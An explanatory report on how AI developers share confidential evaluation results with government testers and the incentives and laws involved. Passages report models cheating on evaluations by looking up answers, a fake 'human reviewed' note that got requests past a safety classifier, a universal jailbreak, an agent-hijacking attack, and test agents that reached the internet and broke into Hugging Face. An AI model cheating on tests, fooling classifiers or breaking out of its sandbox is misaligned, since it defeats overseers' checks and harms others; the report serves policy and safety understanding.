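# Sharing confidential AI evaluation results with government evaluators and helping them interpret the results

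## What developers share with governments and why the results are hard to read

AI developers run structured tests, called evaluations, on their most capable models. These tests check for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer systems or helping someone make a biological weapon, and for how well safeguards prevent misuse. Developers share some of the results confidentially with government evaluators, which are public bodies that test AI models themselves or read developers' test results. A developer's submission is everything it shares about its evaluations, from bare scores to records and written explanations.

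The practice dates from about 2023, when the British and American governments each set up an institute to test advanced models. The American one is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), within the Commerce Department. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on still unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) says that test findings in Britain help developers strengthen their models and decide how to release them, and also reach national security officials. These uses depend on someone in government interpreting the results correctly.

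### What one score leaves open

Suppose a developer writes to an official that its model "solved 12 of 40 hacking tasks". Real evaluations produce scores in this form. The official cannot tell from this score alone which version of the model was tested, what tools it had, how many attempts it got, whether its safeguards were on, or how well people do on the same tasks.

The version matters because developers keep changing a model until its release, and often afterwards. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has considered doing most of its testing on earlier "proxy" models that resemble the final one. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (2024), it said that how to define this similarity is an open scientific question. So the 12 may come from a version that customers never use.

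Test results also depend on the tools a model is given. A language model on its own only produces text. To attack a computer, it needs a scaffold, which is software that gives it tools, memory and a procedure for working through a task. Hacking tests are often "capture the flag" challenges, in which the model must find a string of characters hidden in a target computer system. The same model will find more flags with a scaffold that lets it run commands, read the error messages and try again than with a clumsier one.

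The meaning of a score also depends on how many attempts the model had at each task. Evaluators often report pass@k, which *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, a post by UK AISI researchers, defines as the proportion of tasks that a model solved at least once in k separate tries. If the model had one try per task, a score of 12 out of 40 means that 30 percent of its runs succeeded. If it had ten tries per task, the same score could mean that anywhere from 12 of its 400 runs (3 percent) to 120 (30 percent) succeeded.

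The length of each attempt matters too. Evaluators usually cap it in tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. Extra budget used to make little difference because many models stopped improving early, but UK AISI, working with the security firm Irregular, found that recent models can make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger. In one set of cyber tests in 2026, UK AISI limited models to 2.5 million tokens. In its simulated attacks on whole networks, it allowed up to 100 million and thought that performance would probably have kept improving with more. No standard correction can convert a small-budget score into a large-budget one, because the effect depends on the subject. The Decoder reported in *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do* that all the models plateaued within the normal budget on a medical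 benchmark. Extra computing helped most where a model could check its own work, for instance by running code or testing an exploit. Hacking allows such checks, so the budget could matter a lot for the 12 of 40.

Elicitation is the effort testers make to bring out a model's full ability. It includes scaffolds, budgets, repeated tries, the wording of prompts and extra training on similar tasks. If elicitation is weak, the score will be lower than a determined attacker could get from the model. The score will be too high if testers tune their prompts on the same tasks they later score, so UK AISI keeps the two sets of tasks apart.

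Safeguards are measures such as trained refusals, filters and account checks that stop users from getting harmful help. If they were on during the test, some of the 28 failures may be refusals by a model that could have done the task. Turning them off brings the score closer to the model's underlying ability, but the score then no longer describes the product that the public can use. In a 2026 exercise covering seven models and 122 runs, UK AISI gave the models internet access and switched off the developers' filters for cyber misuse. It noted that the public does not get the models in that state. An official may well want both scores, to see what the model could do if misused and how much the safeguards block.

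To judge whether 12 of 40 is a high or low score, the official also needs a baseline, which is how people or earlier models performed on the same test. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, for example, grades cyber tasks by the amount of human experience they require. A human baseline depends on whether the people had internet access, how much time they had, whether they had a reason to try hard, and whether they were professionals or students. If experts solved 11 of the 40 tasks in a working day, the model's score should worry the official far more than if they solved 38.

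Finally, the 12 successes may themselves be misleading, because a model can reach the flag by a route the test designers didn't intend. When CAISI, the American institute, searched its old test records, it found models that had used the internet to look up walkthroughs and answers to capture-the-flag challenges. In July 2026, UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported that every model the institute had checked for cheating had attempted it at least sometimes. Failures can mislead too. One task in that work was impossible to solve because of a setup error, and failing it would still lower the model's score. To find such cases, evaluators have to read transcripts, the full records of what the model received, wrote and did in each run. UK AISI reviews transcripts by hand for all the capability results it publishes, and CAISI recommends the practice for catching cheating,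 broken tools and broken tasks.

### Access, results and records

When a company says that it "shares" its safety testing with a government, it may mean that it provides access to the model, the results of the company's own evaluations, or the records behind those results. Announcements often don't say which. For example, UK AISI wrote in 2025 that a new partnership with Google DeepMind would enable "shared data access", which could cover a great deal or very little.

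Access to a model lets a government run its own tests under conditions it chooses. This is the best protection against a developer's mistakes or selective reporting, but the quality of access varies. In 2024 UK AISI said that good testing required both the release version of the model and a "helpful only" version, which has not been trained to refuse harmful requests. It also wanted to be able to turn safeguards on and off and train the model further. NIST reported in 2026 that developers frequently give the American institute models with reduced or removed safeguards.

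Time is the other limit on access. UK AISI estimated in 2024 that a light automated round of testing took one to two weeks, including quality checks and reporting, and that the most thorough testing could take several weeks. A developer's staff have usually worked with the model for longer and may know ways to get good performance out of it that a newcomer would miss, so UK AISI also asked for regular technical discussions with them before and during testing.

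The developer's own results tell a government what the company found, including in areas that officials had no time or expertise to test. They also help officials check their own work. If a model solves 12 of 40 tasks in the government's test and 20 of the same 40 in the developer's, the government testers' elicitation may have been too weak, or the two set-ups may have differed in some way that needs investigating. The results alone cannot show that the developer ran the test well.

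Companies have considerable freedom over which results they send to governments. Under its safety framework, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Google DeepMind aims to share relevant information with authorities if a model reaches a critical level of ability and poses an "unmitigated and material risk" to public safety. That information "may include" the design of the evaluations, the results and any checks on their robustness. The assessment gave this commitment half marks because the content remains at the company's discretion. The commitment also wouldn't cover a model that the company judged to be safely below the critical level, though officials might particularly want to check that judgement.

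Records let a government see how a result came about. They include transcripts, the prompts and scaffold settings, the grading rules, and item-level results (the outcome on each of the 40 tasks). Item-level results would show whether the 12 successes were spread across many kinds of hacking or clustered in one, and UK AISI has found that performance can vary greatly between kinds. Transcripts can also reveal behaviour that scores don't measure. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* points out that two models with similar pass rates may differ in how prone they are to take disruptive actions or misreport their progress.

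Records beyond the test itself are also useful. *Facilitate Appropriate Access to AI Systems For Evaluation* (2024), by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, lists things that outside evaluators may need, including documentation, data, code and information about how a company makes testing and release decisions.

Even when a government runs its own tests on a model, it may not get all the records from them. UK AISI's study of cheating examined the written reasoning that models produce as they work, but it left OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 out of that part of the analysis because UK AISI lacked full access to their reasoning.

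### Who receives the results

The main American recipient is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to a House Science Committee hearing paper (2026), the Biden administration founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick restructured and renamed it in June 2025. It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), though its agreements with developers and much of its published work use the older name. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, its remit is to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It cannot compel developers to disclose anything.

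People outside CAISI may see what developers submit to it, since evaluators from across the government can take part in its tests and an interagency group called the TRAINS Taskforce gives regular feedback. The center's place in government is also changing. Two former officials told the Associated Press for *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) that officials at the center were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. The article put the center's budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's, and noted that it had no permanent leader. An earlier report, which Reuters relayed in *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), said that three senior officials would move to the White House. The Associated Press also wrote that the center had stopped publishing its research, which seems too strong because NIST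 lists an item on a Chinese model released in August 2026 and draft guidance open for comment until February 2027.

UK AISI tests models before and after release and works with the National Cyber Security Centre and defence scientists. It also relies on cooperation. Its *Updates on AISI's work* describes its security work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary.

In June 2026, the White House's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave a role to the US National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign signals intelligence and protects government systems. The order calls for a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of AI models, and the NSA's director decides which models meet the threshold for "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release such a model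 to other trusted partners. This is also voluntary, and the order rules out reading it as a licensing requirement. The detailed framework was complete in August, but the White House had still not published it in September, according to CBS News's *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose AI models under the EU's AI Act, which lets the Commission demand documents and information from developers and fine those that refuse. American state agencies have narrower powers and can demand only what a particular statute covers. California, for instance, requires large developers to send its Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. Such a summary may contain no more detail than a bare result like 12 out of 40.

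### The developer as interpreter

The developer knows nearly everything that the score of 12 out of 40 leaves out, because its staff chose the version, built the scaffold, set the budget and saw the failures. No one is better placed to explain the result, but a developer that hopes to release the model soon will usually want the official to conclude that the model's hacking ability is modest.

A developer can make its model look weaker without saying anything false. It can use a small token budget or a simple scaffold, allow only one try at each task, or compare the model with elite professionals, and there can be respectable reasons for each choice. UK AISI itself used a simple scaffold along with its 2.5 million token cap, and acknowledged that together they understated what the models could do. It accepted this because without the cap the models succeeded so often that it could no longer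 calculate the measure it wanted to compare. An official who sees the same choices in a submission can't infer bad faith from them, but still has to consider them when interpreting the results.

The details that would help an official interpret a score are often the ones the developer most wants to keep secret. The prompts and tools that get the best performance from a model are commercial know-how, and a rival could use the model's written reasoning to help train a competing system. Some details are also dangerous, because the transcript of a successful attack may serve as instructions for carrying one out. Removing all of this protects the developer and perhaps the public, but it leaves the official with only the score of 12 out of 40.

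Governments also withhold information from developers. UK AISI has asked for guarantees that developers won't log its tests, and it wants to earn their trust in its results without revealing its full methods. The US government sets its threshold for covered models through a classified process and shares its assessments with developers only "as appropriate". A developer may therefore have to explain its score without knowing exactly what officials will compare it with.

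Better reporting can narrow the gap. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes that evaluation reports give baselines, state which interpretations of a result are valid and which are not, and record any disputes over what it means. Such a card for the hacking test would help an official much more than a single sentence would. In a confidential submission, though, the developer would normally fill in the card, and the official would still need some of the underlying records to check it.

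## Deciding whether to share: the developer's reasons and risks

Developers in Britain and the United States can mostly keep those records and the evaluation results to themselves. According to The Next Web's *Five AI labs now let the US government test their models before release*, the five companies with CAISI agreements by May 2026 (Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI) could leave them at any time, and CAISI could not delay a release. Officials therefore see confidential results mainly when a developer expects the benefits of sharing to outweigh the risks.

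### What developers gain

To judge whether a model's answers would help someone build a weapon, a tester has to know which steps hold real attackers back, and defence and intelligence agencies keep that knowledge secret. UK AISI says that a detailed risk model, a step-by-step account of how an ability could lead to harm, often requires highly sensitive information about the routes to harm and the people who might take them. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) lists cybersecurity, intelligence analysis and threat modelling as expertise that governments bring. Anthropic also worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after American nuclear weapons, on a classifier that spots attempts to misuse its Claude models for nuclear purposes. Anthropic now runs the classifier on real conversations, according to its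 *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership*.

Government testers also find flaws. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) describes two that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. The flaws could have let an attacker take over the computers the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites they had logged in to. CAISI at first thought other defences made the flaws useless to attackers. It then combined them with a way of hijacking the agent itself, and the full attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. CAISI had early access to the product, but it carried out this attack on the version already released to the public.

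UK AISI began attacking the safeguards against biological misuse in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 in May 2025, before the products came out that July and August. It filed more than a dozen detailed reports, some of them about settings that let harmful material in or out without triggering moderation. In response, OpenAI changed its product, how it enforced its rules and how it trained its classifiers. Anthropic gave both institutes early versions of the classifiers that guard its models. The testers found that a false note saying a human had already reviewed a request could get the request past the classifier. They also built a "universal jailbreak", a single method that defeats safeguards across many harmful requests. Anthropic restructured its safeguards because a patch would have blocked only that one method.

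These accounts come from the participants, all of whom want the partnerships to look productive. OpenAI and Anthropic published theirs on the same day in September 2025, and CAISI then cited both as showing concrete improvements from its work. Still, the companies describe particular flaws and what they did about them, which is better evidence than a general statement that collaboration helps. The evidence is mostly about safeguards and product security, where a finding gives the developer something to repair. If a developer tells officials that its model solved 12 of 40 hacking tasks, there may be nothing to repair, and the case for sharing depends more on other benefits.

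One reason to share is credibility. OpenAI says in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that outside assessments protect it against "self-confirmation" and build trust. Schwartz wrote in *Will OpenAI sharing future AI models early with the government improve AI safety* that government approval would help with trust, and that OpenAI wouldn't want a competitor to get it first. But UK AISI said in 2024 that the science was too young for its evaluations to certify a system as safe, so a developer that advertises government testing may be getting credit for an approval that no government gave.

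Sharing can also give a developer influence over future rules. OpenAI says hands-on experience helps governments develop "technically-grounded best practices". Its *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* argues for a stronger CAISI and a single national regime in which the federal government leads the testing of the most advanced systems. If Congress made CAISI's tests compulsory, companies that had spent years working with its staff would start with an advantage. The Next Web sees the voluntary agreements partly as a way to show cooperation before the law compels it. Schwartz worried that OpenAI's lobbying for favourable rules could undermine the point of having an independent institute.

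Finally, early results give governments time to prepare. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* lists governments that "lack the information they need to respond" as one source of risk. Anthropic's Mythos, announced in April 2026, could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Officials who hear of such an ability before release can warn the people who run vulnerable systems. Most of this benefit goes to the public, so it is a weaker reason for a company thinking only of its own interests. However, a company that gave warning will be in a better position if something later goes wrong.

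### What sharing can cost

The material that helps testers most would also help competitors and attackers. Anthropic gave government testers the design of its safeguards, a record of known vulnerabilities and the specific requests that its policies prohibit. This information can leak through computer systems or through staff, since government evaluators and developers hire from the same small pool of people. The White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became CAISI's director, reportedly because of his connection to Anthropic. Whether or not that decision was right, a rival of Anthropic's could reasonably have asked who would read its submissions. Confidentiality law gives developers some protection.

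A submission is also a dated record of what the developer knew. If criminals later use the model in a cyberattack, the victims' lawyers will want to know whether the developer had told officials about the model's hacking ability and released it anyway. A promise of secrecy may not keep the record out of court. Contract excerpts that OpenAI has published require private assessors to keep its information confidential, but allow them to disclose it if a law or court order requires, provided they try to limit the disclosure. However, a court may well be able to order the developer to produce the same results from its own files, so the extra legal risk from sharing comes mainly from alerting an official who would not otherwise have known what to ask for.

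Officials may misread the results. During UK AISI's work on OpenAI's biological safeguards, the testers could see the reasoning of the models that monitored conversations, knew how the safeguards worked and were exempt from account bans. Attackers have none of these advantages, and OpenAI says some of the failures would have been much harder for them to find. By the end of the work, developing a universal attack set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have noticed and banned the attacker. An official who heard only that testers had found a dozen vulnerabilities might think the product was easy to attack. The developer can help prevent this by explaining the test conditions, though it could use the same explanation to play down a serious flaw.

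Sharing results can delay a release, and a worrying result can delay it more. UK AISI starts with quick automated tests and moves to slower manual ones if the findings are concerning or surprising. The developer can release the model without waiting, but it would be doing so during a government investigation it had invited.

Sharing with one government can also mean going against another's wishes. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to UK AISI until the US government had tested them. One reason a senior official gave was that "they're American companies". Anthropic didn't give UK AISI its Mythos 5.1 model. Less than three weeks later, the Telegraph reported that the administration had withdrawn the request, according to *US reverses course on Britain's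 testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026).

Some disputes have been harsher. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance, and the US government later blocked it from releasing its latest models to any foreign national. In July, two people told CNBC that the administration was deciding which companies could use the newest models (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). A White House official denied that the administration approved releases. These disputes were about how models could be used and who could have them, and did not begin with a leaked submission. Still, a developer in the middle of one may well hesitate to show the same government that its model scored high on a hacking evaluation.

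Political pressure could also distort results in the developer's favour. Critics of the White House's informal channel to CAISI's staff fear that officials might change or tone down the center's findings to please technology companies, according to the Associated Press story carried by ABC News. That might help a developer in the short run, but it would make CAISI's favourable findings less credible.

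### When silence counts as bad news

A developer that withholds a result also has to consider what officials will infer from its silence. In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom independently showed that this inference can be enough to make nearly everyone disclose. In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) studied a salesman who can report or conceal facts about a product but cannot misreport them. He thought the same reasoning could apply to a regulated firm trying to persuade a regulator.

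Suppose that many developers each have a test result between 0 and 100, that every value is equally likely, and that a higher number is more reassuring. Officials treat a developer according to the result it shows them. If it shows nothing, they assume its result is the average for silent developers. When everyone is silent, that average is 50, so every developer above 50 gains by disclosing. The average among those who stay silent is then 25, so everyone above 25 gains by disclosing too. The average falls to 12.5, then 6.25, and so on until only a developer with a result of zero has no reason to disclose. Economists call this process unravelling. It can happen without a legal duty to disclose, provided that officials treat silence as a sign of a poor result.

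A cost of disclosure stops the process partway. Suppose that sharing costs each developer 15 points in staff time, delay and exposure to leaks. A developer with result r then gets r − 15 if it shares. If everyone below some cut-off t stays silent, each of them gets the silent average, t/2. A developer exactly at the cut-off does equally well either way:

t − 15 = t/2, so t = 30.

Developers below 30 stay silent, and officials correctly assume that their average is 15. A developer at 40 shares, because it gets 25 after the cost of sharing. A developer at 20 would get only 5 by sharing, so it stays silent and gets 15. Even a developer at 29 does better by staying silent. Officials can't tell the silent developers apart, so they greatly underestimate the one at 29 and overestimate one at 3.

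The cut-off in this example is always twice the cost, so small costs can have large effects. At a cost of 5, only developers with results below 10 stay silent, but at 50 or more, nobody gains by disclosing. The relevant cost is that of showing the result to someone else, not of obtaining it. Levin, Peck and Ye draw this distinction for drug companies, whose expensive trials may serve more to certify a drug's quality than to discover it. An AI developer has usually paid for its tests already, because it needs the results for its own decisions, but it still has to prepare, protect and defend a submission.

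Ronald Dye's *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) gives another reason for silence. It explains why managers hold back information, such as earnings forecasts, that would move the share price without changing the firm's later earnings. Outsiders may not know whether a manager has the information. A silent manager might have bad news or no news, so investors cannot simply assume the worst.

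Suppose that sharing has no drawback for developers and that half of them never ran the test. The silent group then includes these developers, who would average 50 if tested, as well as those hiding poor results. The cut-off works out at about 41, so every developer with a lower result can hide among those with none. If only one developer in ten has no result, the cut-off is still about 24. This harms the developers that never ran the test, because officials think worse of them than they should.

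In February 2025, the American institute made an arrangement similar to Dye's case when it authorised the company Scale AI to test models on its behalf. According to FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation*, developers could have a model tested once and then choose whether to share the results with AI safety institutes around the world. Unless Scale told the institutes who had taken the test, they couldn't know whether a developer that shared no results had done badly or never signed up.

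Evidence from other industries also suggests that unravelling is unreliable. In *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, Dranove and Jin (2010) reviewed research on disclosure, mainly in health care, education and finance, and concluded that unravelling often doesn't happen in practice.

### Choosing which tests to run and report

In these examples, each developer has at most one result. A real developer may test the same model with several scaffolds, token budgets and prompts, and report only some of the outcomes. Milgrom also considered this possibility, noting that an interested party may report only the most favourable facts unless the decision-maker can detect that something is missing.

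Suppose a developer runs several tests whose results are independent of one another, scored on the same scale from 0 to 100, and reports only the best result. The reported result will average 50 with one test, 75 with three and 90 with nine, though the model is no safer. Officials can allow for this if they know how many tests were run. Otherwise, they can't tell whether a high result reflects a safer model or more testing. Repeated tests of a real model tend to give similar results, so the effect would normally be smaller, but it would still raise the reported result.

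A developer can also mislead officials through its choice of test, even if it reports every result. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow imagine a prosecutor who chooses how to investigate but must report the findings in full to a judge. The judge knows that 30 percent of defendants are guilty and convicts whenever guilt is at least as likely as innocence. Suppose the prosecutor picks an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and 3 in 7 innocent ones. Of 100 defendants, it incriminates 30 guilty and 30 innocent people. The judge convicts all 60, despite understanding the method and receiving a truthful report.

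A developer that wants officials to accept its model as safe could run a hacking test with a small token budget. Every harmless model would pass, but so would many dangerous ones. Officials would know the budget and would be right to count a pass as some evidence of safety, but a more demanding test could have separated harmless models from dangerous ones.

The economics fits AI evaluations poorly in several ways. Everyone would like the economists' seller to have a better product, but people disagree about whether a high hacking score is good. It may worry a safety official, please a customer who wants to find bugs, and interest an intelligence agency that wants to use the model. The National Security Agency was using Mythos while the Pentagon was blacklisting its developer. A developer may therefore want to exaggerate its model's abilities to one part of government and understate them to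 another.

Staying silent also has to hurt the developer. A customer who suspects a product can pay less for it, but CAISI and UK AISI cannot block a model on the grounds that its developer has told them little. Their suspicion matters only if it affects contracts, legislation or the decisions of more powerful agencies. Officials also have to be able to understand and trust a disclosed result, which is often hard when a score depends so much on how the developer ran the test. Only a handful of companies build the most capable models, so officials deal with the same ones repeatedly and can remember which were candid. The average behaviour of a large group is therefore at best a rough guide to what these companies will do.

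Officials can learn something from a developer's silence when they know that a result exists and that sharing it would have involved little effort or risk. They should be much more suspicious of a missing result if the developer publicly committed to running the test before every release than if the test was an optional experiment.

### Remedies for selective reporting

One way to prevent selective reporting is for the developer and the government evaluator to agree on the tasks, model version, scaffold, budget and number of attempts before anyone has seen a result. The developer could then no longer pick the most flattering test, and a missing result would be obvious. UK AISI wants to go further and define in advance which results would put a model above a capability threshold. The evaluator needs a real say in the design, because otherwise the developer could propose an easy test and still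 report the results accurately.

However, tests agreed in advance can miss unexpected problems. CAISI found its attack on ChatGPT Agent by pursuing flaws that had at first looked useless, and no preset list of tests would have included them. Developers could also train their models for tests they know are coming. So an agreed set of tests works best as a minimum, with time left for open-ended investigation.

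Requiring developers to report every test run would deal with selection more directly. Officials would see the unfavorable results as well as the favorable ones, and know how many attempts the best score took. But developers test constantly, and a full log would include broken runs, quick experiments and thousands of near-duplicates. A practical rule could require developers to report every completed run of certain tests on versions close to release, and to say how many runs they excluded and briefly explain why. Officials would still depend on the developer to keep an honest log.

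Requiring developers to report every result could also discourage testing. A developer has a reason to test if it can use a good result and withhold a bad one. If it must report everything, and officials assume an average result for untested models, testing won't, on average, improve how they treat the developer, so it might prefer not to know the result. Developers have other reasons to test, including safety and product quality, but the problem is serious enough that a reporting rule should come with a minimum set of required tests.

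Limits on how the government may use a submission, by contrast, lower the cost of sharing. In the example above, cutting the cost from 15 to 5 would persuade developers with results between 10 and 30 to share them. Officials most need to see results of this kind. Asking for less detail might also persuade more developers to share. *Certification Design with Common Values* (2022) finds that a regulator seeking the most transparency would prefer a less precise certificate, because more sellers would then obtain and disclose one. For AI, this benefit has to be weighed against the danger that officials will misread a result that comes with little detail.

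The objection to limiting how officials can use submitted results is that it weakens enforcement. If officials could never act on those results, a developer could report a dangerous one, release the model and then argue that the government had promised not to use the evidence. Developers with the worst results would benefit most. The public may also want reckless developers to face enforcement.

The effect of these limits therefore depends largely on which uses they rule out. Barring officials from passing a submission to competitors, or from using it in an unrelated contract dispute, would remove some of the developer's main fears and weaken safety enforcement only slightly. Banning its use in any investigation would weaken enforcement much more. As a middle option, officials could agree not to use the submission itself as evidence but remain free to establish the same facts independently.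 Similarly, OpenAI's published contract terms let assessors use its confidential information only for their work for the company, but don't restrict what they already knew or obtained properly from someone else. Those assessors have no duty to enforce the law, so a government would need wider exceptions, including one for urgent danger to the public.

Before they decide, developers also need to know what limits apply to the government's use of their results. When the White House announced that its still unpublished testing framework was complete, it gave neither the testing metrics nor a starting date, as Wang reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (2026). A company that hadn't seen the framework could not tell what limits, if any, it would place on that use.

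## Choosing the channel and meeting the legal duties

The channel a developer uses to submit results affects what a government may do with them. The US federal government and Britain rely on agreements that a developer can decline. California and the European Union impose legal duties, and New York and Illinois will do the same from January 1, 2027. No state requires a developer to send officials the detailed results of its pre-release tests. The EU comes closest to requiring this, but a developer can submit the full report on the day the model goes on sale.

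### The federal government

The United States briefly had a compulsory federal channel. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, used the Defense Production Act to make developers report the results of their red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. The requirement initially covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The Commerce Department proposed quarterly reports but never completed the rule. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Loesel (2026) writes in *Washington Doesn’t Need Beijing’s AI Playbook* that Trump had counted the reporting duty among Biden's most "radical practices". Loesel also opposes compulsory review, arguing that an administration able to delay a release could demand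 political concessions in return. Loesel would rather rely on voluntary testing by CAISI.

Anthropic and OpenAI have offered their models for that testing since 2024. The Congressional Research Service notes that the first agreements left out some leading companies and did not provide for telling the public about the tests. In May 2026, CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST said that CAISI had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect the Commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan.

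The agreements let CAISI test models before and after release, in classified facilities if necessary. They also "support information-sharing", but that phrase leaves open whether a developer must share its own results, in what form, and by when. Under the terms NIST has announced, a developer whose model solved 12 of 40 hacking tasks can send CAISI only that score, the transcripts as well, or nothing, though its own agreement may contain stricter terms.

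NIST's stated purposes for the agreements include improving products, helping the government understand what AI can do, and gaining a clear understanding of "the state of international AI competition". Officials could therefore use a hacking score that a company supplied as safety evidence to compare American models with Chinese ones. A developer that objects to such uses should settle the matter in its agreement before submitting anything.

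The Scale AI route, in which the developer decides whether the government sees the results, requires less commitment. Its tests may cover mathematics, reasoning and coding, which suit a general comparison of models but would do little to help an official judge how dangerous a model's hacking ability is. Scale announced the arrangement under the institute's old name, and NIST didn't mention it in its May 2026 announcement, so a developer should check whether the route is still open.

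The newest federal channel comes from section 3 of Executive Order 14409 and covers only cyber abilities. A developer can first ask the government whether a model in development counts as a covered frontier model. If it does, the developer can help choose which "trusted partners" get early access, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The government gets access for up to 30 days before the model is released to these partners, who may receive it weeks before the public does.

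In May, NIST described CAISI as the industry's primary government contact for testing. A month later, the order put the director of the NSA in charge of deciding which models count and gave NIST only a consulting role. A developer's agreement with CAISI may not cover this second channel.

Section 3 provides for access to models and does not mention the developer's own test results, but the Congressional Research Service thinks participating companies may face more probing questions about their models' design, training data and red-team results. Companies will find it hard to prepare because the government's tests are classified. The law firm Ropes & Gray points out that a developer may not know beforehand whether its model will cross the threshold, and that the agencies set the criteria without the public consultation that usually precedes a federal standard. The developer with the result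 of 12 out of 40 would have to ask the government whether its model qualifies.

The order makes access subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. It leaves their details to the framework, which officials completed in August but the White House had still not published in September. Ropes & Gray had advised developers to scrutinise the terms before opting in.

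The order's disclaimer of licensing gives developers limited protection because it applies only to section 3. The government keeps its other powers, and the Congressional Research Service notes that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber abilities. Ropes & Gray adds that voluntary schemes tend to become the expected standard of care once most companies have joined, which would put pressure on any company that stays out.

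### California, New York and Illinois

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, has applied since January 2026. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed its final version in March 2026, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Most of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, also takes effect on January 1, 2027, but its duties on safety frameworks and audits begin a year later, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. Some of the Illinois details below come from the engrossed bill, an intermediate version, so a developer should check them against the final act.

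All three laws cover developers that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations, and place the heaviest duties on "large" developers with annual revenue above $500 million. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, the laws apply to any developer whose models are accessible to users in those states, even if its offices are elsewhere.

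Each law requires a large developer to publish a transparency report when it releases a new model. The report must summarise the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk and their results, and state how far outside evaluators took part. The developer posts it on its website, often as part of the model's system card. The laws don't require the developer to send officials a fuller version.

Officials receive in confidence a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, meaning the company's own use of its models. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, which links to the state's reporting portal, lists only these summaries and reports of safety incidents. So the score of 12 out of 40 for a new product could appear in a public summary without reaching the state's confidential files. Those files could also describe a model that nobody outside the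 company has used.

Internal use deserves attention because companies often run more advanced models internally than they sell, sometimes with fewer safeguards (Narayan, 2026, *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*). In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of a group of AI agents, most of them copies of an unreleased research model. The agents found a way to communicate, got access to the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

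The summaries are due every three months unless the developer adopts another reasonable schedule. In California the developer can choose that schedule itself and tell the Office of Emergency Services in writing. In New York the state office has to agree to the schedule, and so does the Illinois agency under the engrossed bill. None of the laws defines how detailed a summary must be.

The three states also differ over who else may read the summaries. The RAISE Act lets New York's office share them with other government bodies at its discretion. SB 53 expressly lets California officials share incident reports and whistleblowers' reports, including with the federal government, but gives no such permission for the summaries. The engrossed Illinois bill mentions only incident reports. A developer that files the same document in all three states should assume the New York copy could be shared most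 widely, perhaps with CAISI or the NSA. The New York office belongs to the state's Department of Financial Services, and Narayan proposes that states share such reports through a platform that financial regulators already use.

New York and Illinois also require large developers to file a disclosure statement before they develop, deploy or operate a model in the state. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, but includes no test results. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported in November that New York had opened registration, with a deadline of January 1.

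New York's RAISE Act allows the office to consider further reporting requirements by regulation. A proposed second act would give regulators more authority to scrutinise how companies develop models and require independent audits, according to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026).

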